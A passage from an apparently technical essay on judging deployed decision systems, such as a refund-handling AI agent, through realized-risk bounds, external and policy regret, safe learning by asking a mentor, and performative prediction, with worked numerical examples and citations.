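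This cap is useful to a company that knows nothing about the alternatives. Once deployed, the agent would make at most 556 mistakes that some other policy would have avoided, whereas an untested program could make close to 10,000 such mistakes.

But we can't conclude from the cap that the agent did any good. We know only that the other policy's average loss lies between 0 and 1. With a realized risk of 0.05, the difference $\hat R_T - R^{\text{run}}_T(\pi')$ could be anywhere from −0.95, a large benefit, to 0.05, a harm. The difference is 0.04 in the quiet world and −0.25 in the fraud world.

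To show a benefit, the company needs a lower bound on the other policy's loss. If it knew that the old program would have mishandled at least a share $b$ of the requests, the difference would be at most $\varepsilon + C/T - b$. With $b = 0.08$ this is 0.0556 − 0.08 = −0.0244, so the agent would prevent at least 244 mistakes. The company has to get $b$ from outside the run. It could use the old program's error rate last year, but that is a good guide only if this year's customers would have behaved like last year's.

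Outside knowledge can also show that the agent did harm, which the realized risk alone would not show. Under the company's assumption about its staff, always handing over to them would have led to at most 200 mistakes. The shop made 500, so deploying the agent led to at least 300 more.

The cap is also less reassuring if the old program was already very good. In the quiet world, the agent stays within its tolerance but makes five times as many mistakes as the old program would have. The cap applies to the average, so it doesn't limit how many customers fare worse than they would have with the old program.

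The cap on added harm depends on the scale of the losses. In Lekeufack and colleagues' robot-navigation experiment, the loss was a negative distance and could fall well below zero. The controller with the largest step size averaged a loss of −3.60, which was better than its target of −2 but 2.69 higher than the conservative planner's −6.29. On such a scale, the most harm the controller can add is the target minus the lowest possible loss, plus the shrinking margin.

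### When the record includes every kind of action

One might object that the record is richer than the two-worlds example suggests. The agent settled some requests and people decided others, so the company has seen losses for both actions and could perhaps use them to estimate what people would have done with all the requests.

In the run at λ = 0.04, people mishandled 300 of the 4,000 requests they received, or 7.5%. Applying that rate to all 10,000 recorded requests gives an estimate of 750 mistakes. People would have mishandled only 480 of them, because the agent had handled the easy ones itself.

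A better comparison would look at how people and the agent handle similar requests, such as those with the same estimated chance of error. This is impossible when λ is fixed, because all requests with the same estimate go to the same place. If a controller moves λ, a request with an estimate of 0.2 may go to the agent one day and to a person the next. But λ is low after a run of mistakes, perhaps because forged receipts are circulating. People would then receive such requests mostly on bad days, and the comparison would make them look worse than they are.

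*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) examines the fixed-rule version of this problem in a Wisconsin court. A scoring system adds up points for an arrestee's age, criminal history and current charge, and flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of committing a violent crime before trial. The data cover 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomly decided whether the judge saw the scores. The scores followed fixed rules, so no case could have received a different one. Many models of what would happen under other scoring rules therefore fit the data equally well.

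They responded by considering every model consistent with the data and certain assumptions, then choosing the rule that did best against the existing one under the least favorable model. When they gave violent crimes little weight, this method found a safe improvement that classified more arrestees as lower risk, but it kept the existing rule when they gave those crimes a lot of weight. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the overall bail recommendation.

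Research on partial monitoring answers the objection more generally. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback that may not include the loss. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed a classification of all such problems with finitely many actions, outcomes and kinds of feedback. It measures the learner's regret against the best single action in hindsight.

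One of their examples is a spam filter. If the filter can only label a message "spam" or "not spam", and never finds out whether it was right, they call the problem hopeless, because in the worst case the regret grows in proportion to the number of messages, $n$. If the filter can also answer "don't know", it takes a fixed loss each time it does so but learns what the message was. The regret then grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$ if this loss is at most half the loss from an error, and like $n^{2/3}$ if it is larger. In both cases the average regret per message shrinks toward zero.

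So the objection is right about systems that gather the relevant information on purpose, often by choosing some actions at random, but the controller's update rule doesn't do this. The partial-monitoring results also compare actions on a sequence of outcomes that an opponent fixed in advance. As *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) explains, this kind of comparison is inadequate when the opponent adapts to the learner's policy, as the gang does.

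### When bolder settings always lose more

Sometimes an operator knows that a larger λ can never reduce the loss. Lekeufack and colleagues assume this for the batch version of their method. Something similar is true on average in their conveyor-belt simulation, because each grasp fails with a probability of 0.2 times the belt speed. Anyone with this formula could calculate that a speed of 0.25 leads to a 5% failure rate without running the belt at that speed, but the controller doesn't have the formula.

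Under such an assumption, a single run shows the direction in which the number of mistakes would change at another setting, but not the size of the change. If the agent made 420 mistakes at a constant λ of 0.04, it would have made at most 420 on the same requests at 0.02 and at least 420 at 0.10.

When λ changes during the run, we may not be able to tell whether a fixed λ would have led to more or fewer mistakes. Suppose λ was below 0.2 for 6,000 requests, with 300 mistakes, and at or above 0.2 for the other 4,000, with 200 mistakes. If λ had been fixed at 0.2, the first group would have had between 300 and 6,000 mistakes, and the second at most 200. The total could be anything from 300 to 6,200, compared with 500 in the actual run.

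The assumption also has to be true, which can't be confirmed from the record of a single run. It is false in the refund example, where people were worse than the agent at the borderline requests, so more caution led to more mistakes. Even a correct assumption about λ would not help with the old program, which doesn't correspond to any value of λ. The assumption may also hold for each request separately but fail for the whole run, because customers can react to the setting.

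### When only what happened should count

A more philosophical objection is that losses which never occurred should play no part in judging a system. The statistician A. Philip Dawid defended a similar view about forecasts in the 1980s, and called his approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) describes the simplest setting. In each round $n$, a forecaster announces a probability $p_n$ for some event, which then either happens ($y_n = 1$) or doesn't ($y_n = 0$). Under Dawid's prequential principle, a test of the forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the method that produced the forecasts. One such test checks whether the average of $y_n - p_n$ approaches zero.

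*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) illustrates the principle with 2,820 weather forecasts that a Chicago forecaster made between 1972 and 1976. The stated probabilities closely matched how often the events occurred. This record is enough to see that the forecaster was good, without knowing how the forecasts were made or what they would have been in weather that never occurred. Those hypothetical forecasts have no outcomes to check them against. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) describes a way to score forecasters using only their assessments in situations that actually arose.

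The bound on realized risk fits this approach well because anyone with the record can check it. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) places conformal prediction in the same tradition as Dawid's work. The prequential standard seems right for judging whether the agent kept its average loss within the limit, and the old program is irrelevant to that question.

The prequential principle allows a comparison of two forecasters on the same outcomes, as long as the forecasts don't influence those outcomes. Suppose that two forecasters predict rain for the same ten days, one giving a probability of 80% every day and the other 30%, and it rains on eight of the days. The record shows that the first did better, because both forecasters faced the same weather. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) compares two forecasting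 systems in this way, using one observed sequence of data. Choosing between policies is different because a decision can affect the outcome, so a run under one policy may not show what another would have lost.

The shop has no such shared outcome. The record contains only what happened after the agent's decisions, and the old program would have attracted different requests. The record is the same in the quiet world and the fraud world, so a manager who looks only at it must make the same choice in both. If the run were repeated, keeping the agent would cause 400 extra mistakes in the quiet world, and going back to the old program would cause 2,500 extra mistakes in the fraud world.

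Dawid's views don't support using the principle to choose policies. In Vovk and Shafer's *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he calls it "a rather vague principle". He has also long criticized the use of counterfactuals in statistics, and argues that what would have happened to one patient under another treatment has no bearing on what will happen to the next patient. But he distinguishes counterfactuals, which contradict something that has already happened, from hypotheticals, which concern the results of actions one might still take. He accepts that decisions require hypotheticals, in the form of a forecast for each possible action.

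On this view, the manager should ask what the old program would do next year instead of what it would have done last year. That question is more useful for making a decision, but last year's record doesn't answer it either. If the shop brought back the old program tomorrow, the gang would attack in one world and not in the other. The advantage of asking about next year is that the shop can test its forecast by using the old program again, at least for some requests.

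## Regret and policy regret

The realized bound compares the system's losses with a fixed number, the tolerance. Researchers in online learning more often bound regret, the difference between the system's losses and those of an alternative. A regret bound can also hold on every sequence of events, but whether it answers the manager's question about the old program depends on which history the calculation uses for the alternative.

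### External regret

External regret, the most common kind, is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action on the recorded history:

$$\text{ExtReg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_{1:t})-\min_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_{1:t-1},b).$$

The second sum replaces the system's action with $b$ at each step and leaves everything before that step unchanged. Dividing this sum by $T$ gives the one-step average for a policy that always plays $b$.

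In the run at λ = 0.04, the shop mishandled 420 requests. On the same requests, people alone would have mishandled 480 and the agent alone 120 + 100 + 400 = 620. The best fixed action is therefore to hand over every request to a person, and the external regret is 420 − 480 = −60. It is negative because the system chose between agent and person request by request, which a fixed action can't do. Regret depends on which alternatives are compared, and we can also treat each setting of λ as an action. A constant λ of 0.10 would have led to 380 mistakes on the recorded requests, so the regret against that setting is 420 − 380 = 40.

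An algorithm has "no regret" if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. One well-known example is exponential weights, which starts by giving every action the same weight. After each step, it multiplies each action's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss that the action caused or would have caused. It then picks the next action at random, in proportion to the weights. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) gives the standard bound on expected regret for $K$ actions, which is $\sqrt{T\log K/2}$ with the best choice of $\eta$. For two actions and 10,000 requests, the bound is about 59 mistakes.

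To use exponential weights, the shop would have to find out after each request what both the agent and a person would have done with it. A variant called EXP3 needs only the loss of the chosen action. Arora and colleagues quote a bound of $\sqrt{7TK\log K}$ for EXP3, which comes to 312 mistakes in the same case.

Both bounds hold even if an opponent chooses the losses in response to the algorithm's earlier actions, but their meaning changes. If earlier actions don't affect later losses, the second sum is the same whatever actions the algorithm took, so external regret is a true comparison with another policy.

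If earlier actions affect later outcomes, the second sum describes how $b$ would perform in situations created by the agent's choices. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm could then achieve low regret by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose paying a certain kind of doctored claim attracts so many forgers that neither the agent nor the staff can handle any later request correctly. An agent that keeps paying such claims has almost no external regret, because the alternatives now fail as often as it does.

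### Low regret and a met target

Low regret differs from low realized risk even when nobody reacts to the system. If every available action would mishandle 30% of requests, an algorithm can have zero regret and a realized risk of 30%, far above a tolerance of 5%.

The reverse can happen to the controller. The shop in the last section mishandled at least 300 more requests than its staff would have handling every request themselves. If the staff would have been just as accurate on the recorded requests, the external regret is also at least 300, and it would grow by at least 0.03 per request if the run continued the same way. The controller does nothing to reduce this regret, because its update depends only on the gap between the realized loss and ε.

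Angelopoulos and colleagues describe what such a controller does achieve in more general terms. Many online methods adjust a setting θ after each step according to the slope of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would rise if θ were slightly larger. The settings are in "gradient equilibrium" if the average slope along the run tends to zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t(\theta_t)\to 0.$$

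For the controller, $\ell_t-\varepsilon$ takes the place of the slope, so equilibrium means the realized risk tends to ε. For a method that predicts an upper limit, equilibrium means outcomes stay below the limit as often as intended.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that neither gradient equilibrium nor low regret implies the other. In one of their examples, the loss is $|\theta|$ and the setting jumps back and forth across zero. In the shop's case, suppose every refund takes exactly five days to arrive and the shop wants its estimates to be too low half of the time. It meets this target exactly if it alternates between estimates of four and six days. But each estimate is wrong by a day, and a constant estimate of five days would never have been wrong, so the regret over 10,000 refunds is 10,000 days.

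The same pattern appeared in a simulation that ran gradient descent with a constant step size on random data. The average error, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, went to zero, but the regret per step did not. The usual regret guarantees for gradient descent require the step size to shrink over time, whereas gradient equilibrium allows a constant one.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example of the opposite failure. The true value alternates between 0.5 and 1, and a method predicts 0.4 when it is 0.5 and 0.9 when it is 1. The prediction should be at least as high as the true value half of the time, but it never is. The method still has no regret, because it is off by only 0.1 each time, while the best constant prediction is off by 0.25 on average.

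This can't happen in the long run if the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and the method ignores information about individual cases. Under those conditions and a mild smoothness assumption, Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low external regret is enough to meet the target. For arbitrary sequences they use a stricter measure, swap regret, which is calculated separately over the steps that share the same prediction. In the example, replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 would have removed the error on those steps, so the swap regret is large. If the outcomes don't bunch too closely together, low swap regret is equivalent to meeting the target separately for each value the method predicts.

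*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* instead uses "linearized" regret, which replaces each loss curve with its tangent line at the method's prediction. If the slopes of these lines don't average out to zero, an alternative prediction far enough away in one direction will look much better than the method's. Keeping linearized regret low against every alternative therefore requires bringing the average slope to zero, which means meeting the target. Low ordinary regret doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the target is 10% misses, the true value is always $S$, and the method predicts $S+1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$. The method never misses, so it doesn't meet the target, but its ordinary regret after 10,000 steps is at most 20.

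So a company that wants to meet its target and also have low external regret has to require each separately or use one of these stricter measures. These measures all still evaluate the alternatives on the recorded history.

### Policy regret

Policy regret evaluates each alternative on the history that the alternative would have produced. Arora and colleagues define it as the system's total loss minus the total that the best fixed action would have incurred if the system had played it throughout:

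$$\text{PolReg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_{1:t})-\min_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(b,\dots,b).$$

The second sum is a counterfactual for the whole run. In the example, a constant λ of 0.10 would lead to 611 mistakes when customers react to the agent, rather than the 380 calculated from the recorded requests. If that setting is the only alternative, the run at λ = 0.04 has an external regret of 420 − 380 = 40 and a policy regret of 420 − 611 = −191. The company looks too cautious when judged by external regret, even though its caution prevented 191 mistakes.

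Unfortunately, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every world. Arora and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a world in which its policy regret grows in proportion to $T$. The short proof builds on the earlier example in which settling the first request ruins all the others:

1. The algorithm has to choose its first action before it has observed any losses. Let $y$ be an action that it chooses first with some probability $p>0$. If there are two actions, at least one of them has $p\ge 1/2$.
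2. Let $y$ be the ruinous action. The first loss is 0, and every later loss is 1 if the algorithm began with $y$ and 0 if it did not.
3. The algorithm's expected loss is $p(T-1)$. Any fixed action other than $y$ would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$.
4. As before, every available action would have led to the same loss at each step, so the external regret is zero.

With two actions and 10,000 steps, the policy regret is at least 4,999.5. The world in the proof depends on the algorithm, and an algorithm that starts with the other action would lose nothing there. But that algorithm would do badly in a different world, and nothing indicates before the first step which world is real.

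Kim and colleagues prove the same minimum, $(T-1)/2$, for language-model systems that choose between prompts and model versions while in use. One of their examples is a coding agent that works on a series of tasks in the same workspace. If the operator switches the agent from version A to version B, version B inherits the code that version A wrote. Comparing the two versions on that code gives little evidence of how version B would have done from a clean start.

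The damage can also build up over many steps. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss to the copy's probability of choosing it next. Against this opponent, EXP3 spreads its choices evenly and, with two actions, loses about half a unit per step. A player who kept choosing the same action would lose little, because the copy would soon give that action a low probability.

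Policy regret may set an unreasonable standard. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) consider an "unfair" world with two actions. A learner loses nothing as long as it repeats its first action, but once it tries the other, it loses 1 in every later round. Any sensible learner will try both and so incur this permanent loss. They therefore compare the learner with what a fixed strategy could achieve in the learner's situation. That seems a fair way to judge the learner's choices after the damage, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether to deploy the learner, since the company also cares about the damage itself.

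Policy regret becomes much easier to handle if the operator knows how actions change the world. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) studies machines whose next state follows a known equation,

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current state, $u_t$ is the control input and $w_t$ is an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind. After each step, the operator can subtract the known terms to find the disturbance. The operator can then simulate what any other policy would have done in the same wind, including the different states it would have reached. This works because the wind doesn't react to the machine. The shop has no such equation for its customers.

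### A controller that keeps its bound and still does avoidable damage

The world in the impossibility proof violates the eventually safe premise, because even the most cautious setting loses 1 per step after a bad start. A milder version satisfies it. Suppose a loss can now be the share of a request's value that the shop wastes. If the agent settles the first request itself, every later request has a loss of 0.05, whoever handles it. Otherwise, every request has a loss of 0. The first case could arise if the first customer notices a flaw in the agent's refund form and publishes it, so that the shop overpays every later claim by 5%.

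Let ε and η both be 0.05, and let the controller start at λ = 0.3, which is high enough for the agent to settle the first request. The first loss is 0, so λ rises to 0.3025. Each later loss equals the tolerance ε, so λ stays at 0.3025.

The premise holds with $\lambda^{\text{safe}}=0$, $K=1$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{safe}}=0.05$, because the loss at each step never exceeds 0.05 at any setting. The theorem then limits the average loss to 0.05 + 7/10,000 = 0.0507. The realized risk is 9,999 × 0.05/10,000 = 0.049995, which is within both the bound and the tolerance. The external regret is zero, since all actions would have given the same loss at every step. But the policy regret is 499.95 units of loss, because the shop would have lost nothing if people had handled all the requests from the start.

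This is close to the cap on added harm from the last section, which is 507 units here.

A stronger assumption limits the possible damage. If the company knows that cautious settings lose at most 0.02 per step, the lasting damage in this example is at most 0.02 per step, or about 200 units over the run. Starting with a lower λ helps less. It would protect the shop if only the first request were dangerous, but λ rises after every step without a loss, so the agent will eventually settle a request. The first request it settles could do the damage, no matter when it comes.

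### Worlds that forget

An algorithm can achieve low policy regret if the effects of its actions wear off. Suppose the loss at each step depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it. With $m=1$, for example, customers might react to how the shop handled the previous request but to nothing earlier. Arora and colleagues show how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret in this setting, without knowing $m$.

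Their method divides the run into blocks of τ steps. The algorithm chooses an action at the start of each block, and the system repeats it until the block ends. The algorithm then receives the average loss over the block and treats the block as one step. If τ is larger than $m$, only the losses in the first $m$ steps of a block can depend on the previous block's action. After that, the losses are the same as if the system had played the current action all along. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* relies on the same fact for an opponent who responds to the learner's last $m$ policies, and whose response therefore settles once the learner has kept a policy for $m$ rounds.

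Let $R(J)$ be the original algorithm's bound on external regret over $J$ steps. Arora and colleagues prove that the new algorithm satisfies

$$\text{PolReg}_T\;\le\;\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term is the regret over the $T/\tau$ blocks, multiplied by $\tau$ because each block contains $\tau$ steps. The second accounts for a loss of up to 1 on each of the first $m$ steps of every block. The third accounts for an incomplete final block.

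Suppose the shop uses EXP3 with two actions, $m=1$ and blocks of ten requests. For 10,000 requests, the terms are 985, 1,000 and 10, which add up to 1,995. Longer blocks would reduce the second term but increase the first. The best block length grows like $T^{1/3}$, which makes the total grow like $T^{2/3}$ for any finite set of actions.

The result is of little use to the shop on a run of this length, because the controller's realized bound already ensures at most 556 avoidable mistakes, with no assumption about customers' memories beyond the premise. The block method gives a better guarantee on longer runs, because its regret per step goes to zero while the controller's cap never falls below 5% of requests. For a million requests, blocks of 47 give a policy regret of at most about 42,700, while the controller's cap is 50,056.

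Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could beat the rate of $T^{2/3}$. In *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014) report that, apart from logarithmic factors, none can if the algorithm sees only its own losses. The proof uses a setting where each change of action adds to the loss, and an algorithm has to switch back and forth between actions to find out which is better. Dekel and colleagues also give two other settings with the same minimum rate. In one, the loss is the larger of two numbers, one for the current action and one for the previous action, so a single poor choice can raise the loss in two rounds.

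A faster rate is possible if the system gets more information after each step. Kim and colleagues analyze a "lazy" version of exponential weights that rarely changes its action. After each step it keeps the current action with probability $e^{-\eta d}$, where $d$ is the loss that this action would have had at that step if the system had used it from the start. Otherwise it draws a new action according to the weights. With two actions, $m=1$ and 10,000 steps, their bound on the expected policy regret is 177, less than a tenth of the figure for the block method. But the method needs this kind of loss for every action after every step, including the actions it didn't take. The operator of a coding agent might get these losses by running every version in its own copy of the workspace, but the shop can't copy its customers to do the same for each policy.

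Low policy regret also doesn't guarantee a good system, because regret is measured only against a given list of alternatives. Kim and colleagues tested a language model on Spider, a benchmark in which the model turns questions into database queries. A selector that could change only the prompt had lower regret within its own list than one that could also change the model's parameters. But it produced more failures, because its list left out the stronger combinations of prompt and parameters.

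The assumption of limited memory is often hard to justify when the agent deals with people. A customer who has learned that the agent pays for doctored photographs won't forget it after ten correct decisions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) shows that if the players can react to the whole history, worst-case regret also grows in proportion to $T$ when the agent is compared with alternatives that may change strategy during the run.

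### When the two kinds of regret conflict

An algorithm with low policy regret can still have high external regret, even though policy regret seems the more demanding standard. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some worlds with a memory of only a few steps, every sequence of actions makes at least one of the two regrets grow in proportion to $T$.

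This can happen in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma that Poland and Hutter discuss, where the opponent copies the player's previous move. Selfish play always reduces the player's loss in the current round but increases it by more in the next. Suppose the shop can be lenient or strict each day. A lenient day adds 0.1 to that day's loss, because some false claims get through. A strict day avoids this loss but adds 0.3 to the next day's, because annoyed customers file disputes.

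On any recorded history, being strict instead of lenient on a given day saves 0.1 on that day. The external regret is therefore 0.1 times the number of lenient days. Over the whole run, each strict day saves 0.1 and then costs 0.3, so compared with constant leniency it adds 0.2 to the total. The policy regret is 0.2 times the number of strict days, apart from a small correction if the last day is strict. These are the results for 1,000 days:

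| Policy | Total loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lenient | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 500 strict days, then 500 lenient days | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Always strict | 299.7 | 0 | 199.7 |

Every day is either lenient or strict, so external regret and policy regret can't both be small. The shop should clearly be lenient, but an algorithm that minimizes external regret would learn to be strict and so have high policy regret.

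The 2018 paper also gives conditions under which the conflict disappears. If the opponent is also a learner, and both sides use algorithms that have low external regret and change their behavior little when a few recent moves change, then both also have low policy regret. Many standard algorithms, including EXP3, are stable in this sense.

This result is less reassuring for a shop whose customers learn slowly, because Arora, Dinitz and colleagues measure policy regret here by changing only the most recent $m$ actions at each step, where $m$ is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$. A gang that spends a year learning how lenient the shop is would hardly respond to a few changed decisions, so the measure misses how differently the gang might behave if the shop had been strict all year.

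### Irreversible mistakes and asking for help

The block method fails when an action does permanent damage, and the impossibility theorem applies to any learner that has to discover such damage by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can also learn from a mentor. At each step, the learner either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The learner never observes how safe an action was.

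The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. A high average payoff doesn't guarantee a high product. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at each of 10,000 steps has only a 0.0045% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's to shrink toward zero as runs get longer. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to shrink toward zero.

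"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" assumes that the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations. Each situation is a list of $n$ numbers, and using the mentor's action from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ lowers the payoff by at most a constant times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The paper proves that this assumption, called local generalization, is not sufficient if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and chooses the safe action separately in each, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

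The positive result therefore also assumes that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary online setting. Depending on how simple the set is, the situations may also have to come from distributions that are not too concentrated. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the current situation is close enough to an earlier one in which the mentor showed that action. If not, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong actions, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total gap and the rate of asking both go to zero.

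That work compares the agent with a mentor placed in the situations the agent reached, so it has the same weakness as external regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the weakness with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that ends up in Hell counts as successful if the comparison starts there, since nothing it does in Hell makes any difference. The paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned alone from the agent's original starting point. Its agent would ask for help at the first step of this problem, because it has seen no similar situation before.

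The proof splits the regret into a part from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the situations the agent faces, and a part from being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a single mistake can reduce the reward by up to 1 at each of the remaining steps. The regret is therefore at most $T+1$ times the agent's total shortfall in the catastrophe problem. Because that shortfall goes to zero, the regret grows more slowly than $T$.

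However, both the regret and the number of questions grow only slightly more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, they grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers describe each situation. For 10,000 steps, this is 1,000 when $n = 1$ and about 6,600 when $n = 10$. With $n = 10$, it takes $10^{22}$ steps for this quantity to fall to a tenth of the number of steps. Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar situation, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

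For the shop, the mentor would be the staff. The controller hands requests over after losses have occurred, whereas this agent would ask about an unfamiliar request before deciding it. If the assumptions held, the result would also limit how many more mistakes the shop makes than it would have made with people in charge from the start, which the realized bound can't do without outside information. One assumption is that the next situation depends, by a fixed rule, only on the current situation and the action, so customers would have to respond to a decision the same way whether the agent or a person made it. Regret is also measured against the mentor, so if the staff would have settled the ruinous first request themselves, an agent that copied them would have zero regret and the shop would still lose 5% on every later claim.

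## When predictions change the outcomes they are judged by

Unlike a rain forecast, many predictions influence the outcomes they predict. Researchers call these predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route planner. If many drivers take the route it predicts will be fastest, the route becomes congested and the prediction turns out wrong. Similarly, credit applicants may change their finances to get a better score from a lender's model.

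The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are impossible because forecasts change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast $p$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies $R(p)=p$, and this forecast comes true even though people react to it.

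Suppose the refund shop publishes a forecast $p$ of its support line's load, as a share of capacity. Callers avoid busy times, so the actual load is $R(p)=0.8-0.6p$. A forecast of 0.8 keeps so many callers away that the load is only 0.32, but a forecast of 0.5 is accurate because $R(0.5)=0.5$.

### Performative risk, stability and optimality

The modern theory dates from 2020. It describes the response with a distribution map, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution of cases and outcomes, $D(\theta)$, that results from deploying it. Let $\text{Risk}(\theta, D)$ be the expected loss of model $\theta$ on data from $D$. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it produces itself:

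$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

A model $\theta^*$ is performatively stable if no rival does better on the data that $\theta^*$ produces:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta^*, D(\theta^*))\le \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta^*))\quad\text{for every rival }\theta.$$

It is performatively optimal if no rival does better on the data that the rival would itself produce:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta^*, D(\theta^*))\le \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))\quad\text{for every rival }\theta.$$

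Performative stability evaluates alternatives on the data produced by the deployed model, as external regret does, whereas performative optimality evaluates each alternative on the data that its own deployment would produce, as policy regret does.

Realized and counterfactual risk can differ, as in the earlier refund agent example. Customers began to doctor claims after they noticed how the agent behaved at λ = 0.10. The shop then made 421 mistakes in 5,000 requests, an average of 0.084. Suppose people would have handled the doctored claims at λ = 0.04 and caught them all. The table gives the average loss for each setting and kind of request.

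| Setting | Requests that λ = 0.04 produces | Requests that λ = 0.10 produces |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.04 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| λ = 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.084 |

The performative risk is 0.042 for λ = 0.04 and 0.084 for λ = 0.10, so the cautious setting is optimal. But neither setting is stable, because when either is in use, the other would do better on the resulting requests. A company that kept choosing the best λ for its latest requests would switch between the two forever.

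This assumes that customers forget what they have learned and stop doctoring claims whenever the shop goes back to 0.04. The basic theory makes the same assumption, because in it a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before.

Retraining on the latest data converges if people respond mildly enough to the predictions. If the shop starts with a forecast of 0.8 for its support line and then always forecasts the last observed value, its forecasts are 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54. Each is 0.6 times as far from 0.5 as the one before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general theorem that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function curves strongly enough around its minimum and the data change only a little when the model does.

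A company can check whether its model is stable by looking for a better one on current data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Optimality is harder to check because current data generally don't reveal how another model would do after deployment. They split the performative risk of a new model $\theta$ into two parts, where $\phi$ is the current model:

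$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))+\big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

For a move from λ = 0.04 to λ = 0.10, this is 0.084 = 0.038 + 0.046. The company can estimate the 0.038 from its records if it can work out what the agent would have done with the requests that people handled. The 0.046 is the effect of the customers' response, which hasn't happened yet.

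### Perfect calibration with a needless error

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated forecaster can still be a bad one when its forecasts affect outcomes.

Suppose that each morning the shop posts a forecast of the chance that refunds will be late that day. If it posts 50%, worried customers phone to check, and their calls keep the staff so busy that refunds are late on half of those days. If it posts 0%, nobody phones and refunds are never late.

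A shop that always posts 50% is perfectly calibrated. Its squared error is $(1-0.5)^2=0.25$ on days with late refunds and $(0-0.5)^2=0.25$ on the others, so its average error is 1/4. On the same record, a constant forecast of 0% would have an average error of 1/2, and no constant forecast would do better than 50%. But if the shop had actually posted 0% every day, no refunds would have been late and its error would have been zero.

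The shop can't discover this from data it gathers while posting 50%. The data would look the same if customers ignored the forecasts and refunds were late at random on half of all days. In that case, a forecast of 0% really would have an error of 1/2.

### Perdomo's theorems

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that calibrated forecasts are always achievable when forecasts influence outcomes, but that calibrated forecasts can have nearly the highest possible performative risk. The results apply when forecasts can change a case's outcome but not which cases arrive. For example, a doctor's prediction of heart disease may change the patient's treatment but not the patient's age or smoking history.

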